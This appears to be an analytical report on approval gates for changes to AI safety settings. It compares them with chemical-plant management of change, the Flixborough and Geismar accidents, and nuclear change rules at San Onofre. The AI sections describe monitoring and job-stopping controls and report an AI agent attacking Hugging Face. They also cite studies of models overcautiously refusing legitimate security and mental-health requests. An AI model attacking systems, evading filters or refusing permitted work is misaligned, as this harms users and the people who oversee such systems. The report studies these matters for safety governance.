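# Review before implementation: approval gates for changes to AI deployment policies and safety settings

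## What is a review gate, and which AI changes could pass through one?

A review gate is a rule that a change may not take effect until named reviewers have approved it. Chemical plants, nuclear stations, clinical research and banks have worked under such rules for decades. For example, an engineer who wants to replace a pump with a different model writes a proposal, and people from other departments examine and sign it before work begins. The reviewers often form a cross-functional committee, with members from several departments such as engineering, safety, security, legal and operations.

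Companies that run large AI models change them constantly after release. Some changes are to the deployment policy, which sets out the developer's rules on who may use a model, for what, and with which tools and safeguards. Others are to safety settings, the adjustable parts of a running system that affect harm, such as the standing instructions a model receives or the filters around it. Unlike a new pump, some of these changes can reach every user within minutes. It is an open question whether a gate designed for pumps could govern such changes.

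### The parts of a gate

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a review gate in its catalogue of security controls, and CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the relevant control. An organisation must first determine which types of change the control covers. It must then review each proposal and approve or disapprove it, with explicit attention to its effects on security and privacy, document the decision, implement the approved changes, and keep the records for a set period. NIST's discussion of the control, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, includes changes to configuration settings as well as unscheduled and unauthorised changes, so the control covers much more than new software.

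A review gate has six parts. The first is a trigger, which defines what counts as a change; anything outside that definition never reaches a reviewer. The second is screening, in which somebody decides whether the change needs full review and who should do it. Third, the proposer supplies evidence, such as test results or an analysis of what could go wrong. Fourth, named approvers examine that evidence. Fifth, the approvers need the power to refuse the change, because otherwise they are only being told about it. Sixth, a record of what they decided and why lets an investigator compare what was promised with what happened. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-3 Configuration Change Control* shows how modest these arrangements can be. The university keeps its change records for at least 365 days and convenes a Change Advisory Board once a week.

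Gates often merge the question of whether a change is safe with the question of who may approve it, though the two are better kept apart. Judging safety takes evidence and expertise, while an organisation's rules determine who has the authority to approve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main document on severe risks, assigns a cross-functional Safety Advisory Group to recommend which safeguards a model needs. Such a recommendation answers the safety question but does not establish who may approve the change.

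Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 to track and stop research jobs, is nearly the reverse case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs a link to an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. Each time the job needs output from the model, software checks whether the job is still authorised. It checks only authorisation, so a job with a poor but approved safety case still passes. The opposite failure can also happen, when an engineer correctly fixes a harmful setting without permission to change it. If an organisation treats a signature as proof of safety, or a good test result as permission, it loses one of the two checks it meant to have.

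### The settings, and how developers push them

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the developer or operator gives a model before the user's messages. Changing it means editing the text and publishing the new version, with no retraining. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a first repair for a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff pushed the changes late on a Sunday night and began withdrawing the update itself on Monday.

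Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check what goes into a model and what comes out. The classifier threshold is the score above which a classifier blocks or flags a request or an answer. A developer can move the threshold by changing a number, but retraining the classifier to follow different rules takes far longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such retraining. Claude Fable 5 is one of Anthropic's most capable models, and when its biology classifier is triggered, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate restricted from permitted content and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then wrote new training data, retrained the classifier and verified that it was still generally triggered by harmful and dual-use research biology. In Anthropic's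 own tests, the new version cut these diversions by about 85%.

Refusal and content rules determine which subjects a model should decline and how much detail it may give on the rest. Developers can put these rules in the system prompt, a classifier or the model's training, and that choice affects how quickly they can change them. OpenAI's *Safety* news listing dates one package of such changes to 30 October 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, ChatGPT would still explain past mass attacks and their effects on society, but would say much less about the weapons and how the attackers obtained them.

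In the same package, OpenAI tightened age limits by strengthening a system that estimates a user's age from behaviour and gives a restricted version to anyone it classifies as under 18. The age limit therefore also depends partly on a classifier, and an adult misclassified as a minor gets the restricted version.

Tool permissions determine what a model can do besides write, such as run code or reach the internet. After a security incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use internet tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a narrower route for code execution and assessed each job individually before letting it resume. These were internal research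 systems, but public products have the same kind of switch.

Access tiers give different customers different safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, offers verified professionals several Claude models with more permissive biology filters. The list of people and the settings on their accounts change, while the model stays the same.

Monitoring coverage is the share of activity that a developer's detection systems examine. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool use by Astra, its most capable model line, after deciding on 7 August 2026 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity, which gives a developer an ongoing reason to reduce coverage later. Privacy promises also limit coverage. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised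 a system that would detect misuse while the data stayed in cloud storage controlled by the customer. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November.

Updating the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the most far-reaching change on the list. New weights can alter behaviour everywhere at once, including where nobody intended a change.

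In the table, a staged rollout means releasing a change to a small share of users or machines first and widening the release only if the measurements stay good. A rollback returns a system to its previous version or setting.

| Change | Time to full effect | Ease of rollback |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One overnight push in April 2025, with no figure in minutes (OpenAI) | Easy: restore the old text (inference) |
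| Classifier threshold or rules | Several weeks to rewrite and retrain a classifier, with no figure for the push (Anthropic) | Easy if the developer keeps the old number or classifier (inference) |
| Refusal and content rules | Rollout to start within weeks and continue in steps (TecnoAndroid, on OpenAI) | Easy in a prompt, slow in trained weights (inference) |
| Age limits | As for content rules (TecnoAndroid, on OpenAI) | Easy to switch off (inference) |
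| Tool permissions | No figure for the pause; many research jobs still waiting in mid-August 2026 (Help Net Security) | Withdrawing is quicker than restoring, which went job by job (Help Net Security) |
| Access tiers | Customer by customer, after verification (inference) | Easy to revoke, but users keep the answers they have (inference) |
| Monitoring coverage | From a September 2026 announcement to a public beta in November (Anthropic, Kovacs) | Easy to switch off; unwatched activity may leave nothing to examine later (inference) |
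| Model weights | Two days, 24–25 April 2025 (OpenAI) | About 24 hours (OpenAI) |

The table relies on inference more than is ideal, because developers publish the time of a push mostly when something has gone wrong. Stopping a system is also different from rolling it back. Raj reports that Control Room ends a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop it. OpenAI has separate tools for taking down its public models.

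### Approving a model, and approving a change to it

The gates that OpenAI describes most fully apply to new models. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise covers a model's research, internal deployment and external deployment. Reviewers at these gates ask what the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and if they refuse approval, the model is not yet deployed.

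Approving a change after launch differs from approving the launch itself because people already use the system. Rejecting the change leaves the old setting in place, which may be the harmful one. These changes are also smaller and more frequent than launches. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of launching it there, and an update often combined many minor adjustments that staff had tested separately. Combining adjustments that look good individually can cause harm, which OpenAI suspects happened in April 2025.

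AI models tend to get fewer checks after launch. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that a candidate update went through automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and a small A/B test, in which some users receive the new version and the rest keep the old. The company reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model, for frontier models and risky new products. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that have had further training. Fortune (2025) quotes him accusing the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he welcomed the update overall. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was under way in August 2026, so the wording he criticised may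 change.

Another reason to treat later changes as separate decisions is that a launch approval depends on the safeguards in place at the time. OpenAI takes its safeguards into account when it estimates the likelihood of severe harm, so weakening a safeguard later removes part of the basis for the approval, even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic's change to the biology block on Fable 5 is an ordinary, openly explained example. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and released it with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it narrowed the block. Whether the release was still justified then depended on how well a retrained classifier could tell questions about lab results from questions about pathogens.

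### Loosening and tightening

A loosening change removes or weakens a safeguard, and a tightening change adds or strengthens one. The direction is easy to tell when a filter blocks any request whose classifier score *s* is greater than a threshold *t*. Raising *t* loosens the filter, and lowering *t* tightens it.

A tighter setting is not automatically safer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and lowering *t* raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 2%. The filter then blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests to catch at most 100 more harmful ones. That may be worthwhile for biological weapons, and Anthropic defended its launch setting on this ground, but it could be a terrible trade-off for milder harms. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects, sometimes on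 harmless requests. An average like that can hide a group of users for whom the filter fires constantly.

The clearest cases of harm from tight safety settings come from computer security. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on their own machines. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders cannot have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" in the middle of an incident. His company's business is open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the requests were in fact blocked.

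Wider evidence supports this. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US collegiate competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security-sensitive terms. Because the prompts came from a sanctioned contest, the study is a good test of wrongful refusal, but it can't show how many real attacks the same caution prevents. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that refusal mechanisms can block defenders and still let through attackers who disguise their purpose. It proposes judging a request by its content, weighing what it would contribute to an attack against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it.

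Tight settings can also harm people in distress. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested eight models on three datasets about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Its results suggest that a disclosure can trigger a generic refusal when withdrawing from the conversation may be the wrong response. The study does not recommend abolishing refusal, and it also examines the risks of models engaging. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), researchers interviewed people about refusals in mental-health support. Participants said that being misread could feel insulting, and they wanted the system to ask what they meant before refusing. They also accepted that some users are malicious, and that guarding against them is in tension with giving users a chance to explain.

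Some changes can't be classed simply as tightening or loosening. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits, the working attacks that use them. Anthropic says that allowing the vulnerability searches is part of the reason its newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false alarms. Fable 5 also has safeguards against its use in developing rival frontier models, and about a day after launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible to users. This gives honest users an explanation but also shows users trying to evade the filter when it has caught them. Whoever screens changes for review would have to decide how to classify that change. Exempting every tightening change from review would let through those that harm defenders and people in distress.

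Delay also has drawbacks. Waiting for a weekly board, such as the one in Corpus Christi, would have added little to the weeks Anthropic spent on its biology classifier, and fresh reviewers might well have caught something. The same wait before OpenAI's Sunday-night edit could have left people with a faulty model for days. This raises the question of what a committee can add when a change takes minutes to push.

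## How do chemical plants approve changes?

A change to a chemical plant usually needs design work, parts and a shutdown, so there is time to review it. Chemical engineers call this review "management of change". US law requires it at sites that hold more than a set quantity of a highly hazardous chemical, and at most sites with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. The requirement is in paragraph (l) of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), a standard issued by the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The standard took effect on 26 May 1992 (OSHA, 1992).

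### What the rule requires

An employer must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to any facilities that affect a hazardous process. Before a change goes ahead, the procedures must address five matters: the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any revisions to the operating procedures, the time period necessary for the change, and the authorisation it needs. If an engineer wants to fit a more powerful pump, for example, the technical basis might be that higher production needs more flow, and one safety question might be whether the pipes downstream can take the extra pressure.

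Before the altered part of the plant starts up, the employer must inform and train the operators, and any maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects. The employer may also need to update the operating procedures and the process safety information, which includes the piping diagrams, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the design of the pressure relief system. If the diagrams are out of date, the next engineer to propose a change will rely on an inaccurate description of the plant.

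The rule doesn't say who must approve a change, and it doesn't require a committee. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* suggests matching the review to the change. For a minor, well-understood change, one authorised person with a checklist may be enough. For a complex one, it suggests a formal hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Each employer decides which changes are complex enough for the fuller review.

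Paragraph (i) adds a separate check, the pre-startup safety review, for new facilities and for modifications big enough to alter the process safety information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the equipment, the employer must confirm that the construction matches the design specifications, that adequate procedures are in place, that operators have finished their training and that the change has met the management of change requirements in paragraph (l). The review can catch construction errors, such as a wrong valve, that management of change could miss because it evaluates the proposal.

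### Changes that skip the review, and temporary ones that may not

A replacement in kind is exempt from management of change. OSHA defines it as a replacement "which satisfies the design specification". A new pump therefore needs a review only if it falls outside the old pump's specification. Without such an exemption, plants would need signatures for every worn gasket they replaced.

The exemption can let an unsafe part through as a like-for-like swap if the specification omits a property that turns out to matter, such as how a seal reacts to a particular chemical. OSHA's guidance lists changes in construction materials as changes that need managing, and mentions replacing a steel valve with a brass one as a subtle change that could affect how people should operate the plant. Someone has to notice the difference before any review can begin. Nuclear stations use a more formal screening test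 to decide which changes need outside approval.

Operators may adjust temperatures, pressures and flow rates within limits the employer has already set. OSHA's guidance calls for review and approval only when they go outside those limits.

Temporary changes are not exempt from the management-of-change procedure. OSHA advises employers to set a time limit for each one and monitor it, because temporary changes tend to become permanent. Employers should also use the procedure to make sure that the equipment returns to its original condition afterwards. A temporary pipe at Flixborough, in England, is the standard example of what can go wrong.

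### Flixborough, 1974

The Nypro works at Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. One part of the process sent hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a liquid that burns much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors. On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and an inspection the next morning revealed a crack about six feet long. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official Court of Inquiry, describes what the staff did next.

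Six managers and engineers met that morning and decided to remove the cracked reactor, connect the fourth reactor to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart. Only one of them was seriously concerned about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked or had inspected the other five. They all saw the bypass as a routine plumbing job, and none of them noticed that the two openings it would connect were at different heights.

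The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow, and checked that a straight pipe of that size would withstand the working pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so the bypass needed bends. Staff welded it from three lengths of pipe and attached it at each end to bellows, flexible joints that let pipework expand. The pressure then pushed sideways on the bellows, which were not designed for such a load. The manufacturer's guide contained a clear warning against this arrangement, but nobody consulted it. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody pressure-tested the assembly before fitting it. The bypass was ready by the evening of 29 March, the day after the meeting.

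The plant exploded on Saturday 1 June and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Many more people would have been at the plant on a working day. The explosion damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. The court considered rival explanations, including an earlier failure in a smaller pipe, but it "came firmly to the conclusion" that the temporary bypass had failed, according to the statement to Parliament in Hansard (1975).

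The bypass also undermined the plant's safety valves, although nobody had altered them. The valves opened at 11 kg/cm², or about 10.8 bar. During start-up, at least one technician let the pressure rise somewhat above its normal level before venting the excess. The court found no danger in this with the plant as designed, because the valves would open long before anything broke. Later calculations, reported in The Chemical Engineer (2024), showed that the new bellows could withstand normal operation but would very probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. The pipework could therefore burst before the safety valves opened, which a reviewer could have found only by looking beyond the new pipe.

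Nypro also had no works engineer to consult. The last one, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and the company had not yet replaced him. It had told the remaining engineers that they could call an engineer at a related company if they had problems, but nobody thought the bypass was a problem, so nobody called him. He told the inquiry that, if asked, he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors before a restart. A review gate could have helped by making the call compulsory, whether or not the people on site saw a need for it.

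Inspecting the other reactors would also have kept the plant shut for several days, and the court believed, though it was not certain, that somebody would have spotted at least some of the design problems in that time. It cleared everyone of knowingly taking a dangerous course and blamed the oversight largely on their wish to resume production.

Management of change was not widely appreciated in 1974, according to Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On*. Under the later American rule, Nypro would have had to state a technical basis for the bypass, and a pre-startup reviewer would have looked for a design specification and found only a chalk drawing. The loss of the works engineer might also have needed a review, because a 2009 OSHA memorandum brings some staffing changes and reorganisations under the rule, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't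 Run a Refinery*. These requirements would not have guaranteed a better pipe, because a reviewer with no training in mechanical engineering could have approved the bypass as readily as the meeting did.

### Williams Geismar, 2001 to 2013

At the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, six departments took part in a written management-of-change procedure. A change they approved in 2001 led to two deaths in 2013. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but doesn't regulate the industry, traced the history in *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016).

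The plant separated propylene from propane in a distillation column heated by two reboilers. In each reboiler, hot water ran through tubes inside a shell and boiled the liquid propane around the tubes. Both reboilers originally ran all the time, with open pipes to the column, so a relief valve at the top of the column protected them from excess pressure. But the water gradually clogged the tubes, and cleaning them meant stopping the column. In 2000, management approved $270,000 for valves on these and four other heat exchangers, so that one reboiler could run while the other was out of use.

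The new valves created a hazard because closing them cut a reboiler off from its relief valve. If the shell contained liquid propane and someone turned on the hot water, the propane would expand with no outlet.

Williams installed the valves during a shutdown between 4 January and 20 February 2001, and did the pre-startup review on 1 February. It did not open the management-of-change review until 2 March, and approved it on 6 April, when the plant was already running with the valves. The document went from one manager to the next, and the managers of the operations, maintenance, technical, environmental, safety and project engineering departments answered a checklist with "yes", "no" or "n/a".

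The reviewers answered that the new valves did not need to be locked open and that the change did not call for a full hazard analysis. They also accepted the existing operating procedures. The relevant one, a general procedure last revised in 1996, assumed that the process fluid was inside the tubes, but in these reboilers it was outside them. CSB concluded that the reviewers had concentrated on the valves' paperwork and maintenance and had neglected how the valves affected the rest of the process. This was much the same mistake as at Flixborough, although these reviewers had a form to work from.

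The form may have made things worse, because its checklist listed only one protection against excess pressure, a car seal, which locks a valve in position. Industry guidance assumes that a car seal will fail about one time in ten when needed, compared with one in a hundred for a relief valve. The pre-startup form had 21 questions, and management approved it even though the reviewers had left blank the ones about hazard analysis, operator training and whether the relief system was ready.

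Williams had several later chances to find and fix the problem. Most came from process hazard analyses, the studies of a whole process that OSHA requires at least every five years.

| Year | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A hazard analysis team considered what would happen if the new valves were shut | The team predicted a minor upset and missed the excess pressure |
| 2006 | The next team saw the hazard and recommended locking open a valve on each reboiler | Staff locked open a valve only on the running reboiler; the company recorded the job as complete in January 2010 |
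| 2008 | A contractor's engineer found the same hazard and emailed a Williams engineer | The company relied on the 2006 plan and opened no new action |
| 2011 | A third team read in the records that valves on both reboilers were locked open | Nobody checked the equipment, and the team rated excess pressure "improbable" |
| 2012 | A records coordinator wrote that only the running reboiler's valve should be locked | Management closed the matter without checking that the fix was what the team had intended |

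On 13 June 2013 a supervisor was looking into a drop in water flow. The CSB thinks he probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler, which had been out of use for 16 months. Nobody knew that propane had got into it. The shell burst about three minutes later. He and an operator were killed, and 167 people reported injuries.

Locking the valves open, as the 2006 team recommended, was a tightening change. Williams didn't put it through management of change or a pre-startup review, and the CSB found that key operations staff probably didn't realise it needed them. A pre-startup review would have sent somebody to look at both reboilers, where they could easily have seen that a seal was missing. A company stops looking for a hazard once it believes it has fixed it, which is another reason to review tightening changes too.

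After the explosion, Williams fitted a relief valve to each reboiler and replaced the desk-to-desk review with a meeting. One employee told the CSB that answering one person's question now led others to ask new ones. This is plausible, and industry guidance also favours meetings, but it is the impression of someone who works in the new system, not a measured improvement. The decision to build the Flixborough bypass also came out of a meeting. Discussing a change helps most when someone present has the relevant expertise or recognises that nobody there does.

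The fines for the violations OSHA identified after the explosion totaled $36,000, about 13% of the budget for the valves.

### Why accident counts are hard to read

Two disasters are too few to show how often poor management of change causes accidents. OSHA says that temporary changes have caused "a number of catastrophes over the years", but doesn't say how many. Counting the accidents that investigators blame on a missing or inadequate review would help show where they find weaknesses, but would provide little evidence of how well reviews work.

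An invented example shows why. Suppose that plants make 1,000 changes, ten of which lead to accidents, and investigators find a poor review behind three of the ten. If 100 of the 1,000 changes had poor reviews, then 3% of the poorly reviewed changes led to accidents, against about 0.8% of the rest, and good reviews look valuable. If 500 had poor reviews, the rates are 0.6% and 1.4%, and good reviews seem to do harm. The headline figure is 30% in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how many poorly reviewed changes did not lead to accidents. Accident investigators have little reason to look at those changes.

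Accident reports also leave out the accidents that a review prevented. If an engineer at Geismar had pointed out the pressure hazard in 2000, the plant would have bought relief valves and nobody would have written a report. Investigators also judge a review knowing that an accident followed. The blank answers on a 2001 form look damning after a reboiler has exploded, but plants that have had no accident may have similar forms on file. Geismar itself is hard to classify, because the company reviewed one change late and badly, skipped the review of another, and had no written procedure for the work the supervisor was doing.

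Better data would have to come from the plants. CSB recommended that Williams measure whether it had reviewed every change that needed review, and how good and complete the reviews were. A record of the proposals that reviewers rejected or altered, with their reasons, would come closer to showing which problems review prevents, though someone would still have to judge which of those proposals would have caused harm.

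### Why the gate suits a chemical plant

Physical changes are usually slow, which leaves time for review. At Geismar, funding had to be approved in 2000 before the valves could be installed during a shutdown early the next year, and any of those steps could have waited for a review. The pre-startup review also has a definite deadline, because it must be complete before hazardous chemicals enter the equipment. But some physical changes are quick. At Flixborough, the staff built their bypass in under two days.

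Physical changes are also visible, so an inspector can compare a valve with its drawing, or see whether a seal is in place, even if the paperwork is wrong. After the explosion, Williams began checking its diagrams against the equipment before each hazard analysis. A visible problem can still be missed if nobody checks for it, as the unsealed valve at Geismar was for years.

Finally, a change at one plant doesn't alter the equipment at others. The Geismar plant in Louisiana had about 110 employees, so the company could have identified everyone who needed training on the new valves. An explosion can injure people well beyond the plant, but engineers elsewhere can learn from the accident before they make the same change.

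Some changes inside a plant have fewer of these advantages. OSHA's guidance also covers revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms and interlocks, the automatic devices that prevent unsafe operation. An engineer may be able to change an alarm setting without ordering a part or waiting for a shutdown, and a colleague walking past the equipment would not see the change. The effects still stay within one plant, and the employer can warn operators before the new setting takes effect.

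## How do nuclear power, clinical research and medical devices decide who must approve a change?

A chemical company can mostly decide for itself who must approve a change to its plant. In US nuclear power, clinical research and medical devices, the law reserves some approvals for a body outside the team that wants the change. That body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors, an ethics board for studies, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices. An ethics board reviews nearly every change to a study. The NRC and the FDA could not review every change to every reactor and device, so they need rules to identify the changes that matter enough to review.

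### The eight criteria for nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's licence is based on its final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant, analyses possible accidents and shows that the safety systems would handle them. The licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the operator may run the plant.

The rule on changes is 10 CFR 50.59, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives in full. An operator may change the plant or procedures described in the report without the NRC's prior approval, provided that the change doesn't alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. Otherwise the operator must first obtain a licence amendment. The criteria cover any change that would:

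1. make an accident that the report already analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make equipment that matters for safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't analyse;
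6. create the possibility of an equipment malfunction with a result that the report doesn't analyse;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from a calculation method that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The eighth criterion covers calculation methods because an operator could otherwise make a weak design pass by switching to a more forgiving method. Operators can still adjust a method without asking the NRC if the results are more cautious or essentially the same, and they can adopt a different one if the NRC has approved it for that purpose.

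The NRC (1999) introduced the allowance for "minimal" increases. Before that, a change needed approval if it might increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident at all. Operators now compare each change with the current safety report, which includes earlier changes they made without approval. A series of small increases could therefore add up, although operators must send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every two years.

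Operators apply the eight criteria late in the process, according to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, a report by three senior NRC officials (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). People who did not produce the design must first verify it. Someone then screens the change to decide whether it needs an evaluation. An identical replacement doesn't, because NRC-endorsed guidance treats it as maintenance. If the change does need an evaluation, the operator's staff compare it with the criteria and write down their reasons. If it meets any of them, the operator can redesign the change so that it no longer needs approval, or apply for an amendment, which brings public notice, a chance for members of the public to request a hearing, and a written safety evaluation by NRC staff.

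US plants have long had a committee, often called the plant operations review committee, that reviews changes affecting nuclear safety, including the written evaluations under 50.59, and advises the plant manager. Its members typically come from departments such as operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry and radiation protection. The plant's technical specifications or its quality assurance programme usually set out the committee's membership and duties. The 50.59 rule itself doesn't require a committee or specify who at the plant must carry out the evaluation.

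The committee and the criteria can help only if someone notices what a change will do. The new valves at Geismar made possible a malfunction that nobody had analysed, so in a reactor they might well have met the sixth criterion. But the six departments that reviewed the valves didn't see the hazard, so they would probably have concluded that the criterion wasn't met.

### San Onofre, 2010 to 2013

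San Onofre was a nuclear plant in southern California with two working reactors, Units 2 and 3. The operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 in January 2011. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils separate water around them to make steam for the turbines. The tube walls also keep the radioactive reactor water out of the rest of the plant.

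The new generators, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, differed from the old ones. According to Utility Dive, a trade news site, their tubes used an alloy that resisted corrosion better but transferred about 10% less heat, so the generators were larger and had more tubes. Edison evaluated the replacement under 50.59 and concluded that it needed the NRC's approval only for related changes to the technical specifications, such as the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation for Unit 2 in 2009 and raised no issues.

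On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 leaked and Edison shut the reactor down. The company estimated that the release gave a member of the public about one two-millionth of the annual radiation limit. More worryingly, the inspection that followed found that more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against one another after about a year of use, and that two in Unit 2 had similar wear. Because of a design error, conditions around the tubes were harsher than the designers had expected, and the U-shaped bends vibrated until the tubes rubbed together. Edison never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it announced that it would retire the plant. Under a later settlement, the owners' share of the costs was more than $1.4 billion, according to Utility Dive.

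Members of Congress and campaign groups wanted to know how a company could replace such large components without an amendment. The NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, investigated and published its findings in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014). According to Dapas and colleagues' summary, it found that the 2009 inspectors had missed opportunities to identify weaknesses in Edison's screening and evaluation. The team that investigated the leak in 2012 had not recorded a conclusion on whether Edison needed an amendment, and NRC staff had been inconsistent in reviewing the plant's updates to its safety report. Utility Dive reports that an unnamed former NRC official told the inquiry that an amendment review might have uncovered the design flaw.

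The weaknesses in the evaluation concerned calculation methods. Edison had changed the computer program it used for stress analysis without showing that the NRC had approved the new one for that use. It had also changed at least 14 methods listed in the safety report without recognising that these changes needed an evaluation, according to a notice the NRC (2016) sent to other operators. Inspectors classed the change of program as a minor violation. They never inspected the 14 methods, because the issue came up after Edison had decided to close the plant.

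NRC staff drew a different lesson. Dapas and colleagues argue that 50.59 determines whether the NRC must approve a change and is "not a process for verifying design adequacy", which the operator is supposed to have done already. At San Onofre, the NRC found that Edison had not properly verified the flow and vibration calculations, which violated a separate rule on design control. Nobody had recognised the error, so even a careful answer to all eight criteria would have relied on the wrong figures. The staff also reported that the 2012 investigation and its follow-up had found Edison's decision not to seek an amendment for the replacement consistent with 50.59. That finding came before anyone raised the 14 unevaluated methods, so it does not fully settle whether the decision complied.

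The staff are probably right that a better evaluation under 50.59 would not have prevented the leak, but an amendment review might still have caught the error, since it would have given engineers from outside the project a reason to examine the design. In response to San Onofre, the staff were working with industry to update technical standards, which suggests that reviewers in 2009 would have had weaker standards to check the design against. But they were also revising inspection procedures to flag major modifications that might need expert review before operation, which suggests that they thought experts could catch such errors. The former official claimed only that a review "might" have found the flaw, and had the benefit of hindsight.

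Some members of the public suspected that Edison had designed the generators to avoid an amendment. The staff replied that companies may do this, because a change that doesn't meet any of the criteria "demonstrates the continued adequate protection of public health and safety". This is hard to reconcile with their statement in the same report that 50.59 is not "the final determination of safety". If the criteria only determine who must approve a change, then meeting none of them is little evidence that the design works. A company that redesigns a change to avoid outside review has more reason to check it carefully, because the regulator won't examine it as closely.

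The same argument about who had to approve a change delayed the restart. In March 2012 the NRC sent Edison a letter confirming the steps the company had agreed to take before restarting the reactors. Edison later proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days before inspecting its tubes again. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the NRC was in effect amending the licence without offering the public a hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed in May 2013. By then Edison had applied for a licence amendment to limit the reactor's power, but it retired the plant before the NRC decided. The NRC's commissioners then set aside the board's ruling because the closure had made it moot.

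In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting operators make more changes without asking first. They could use estimates of accident probability to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). They could also change some calculation methods without prior approval if they had an acceptable programme for checking those methods. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the current rule can force an operator to seek an amendment merely because a better tool differs from the one in its safety report, and that the NRC would rather review how operators check their models than review every model.

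That would remove some pointless applications. It would also rely more on the operator's own checking, which failed at San Onofre. But keeping the present rule only helps if the NRC has enough good reviewers. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The final rule is planned for 29 December 2026, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

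### When waiting for approval would be dangerous

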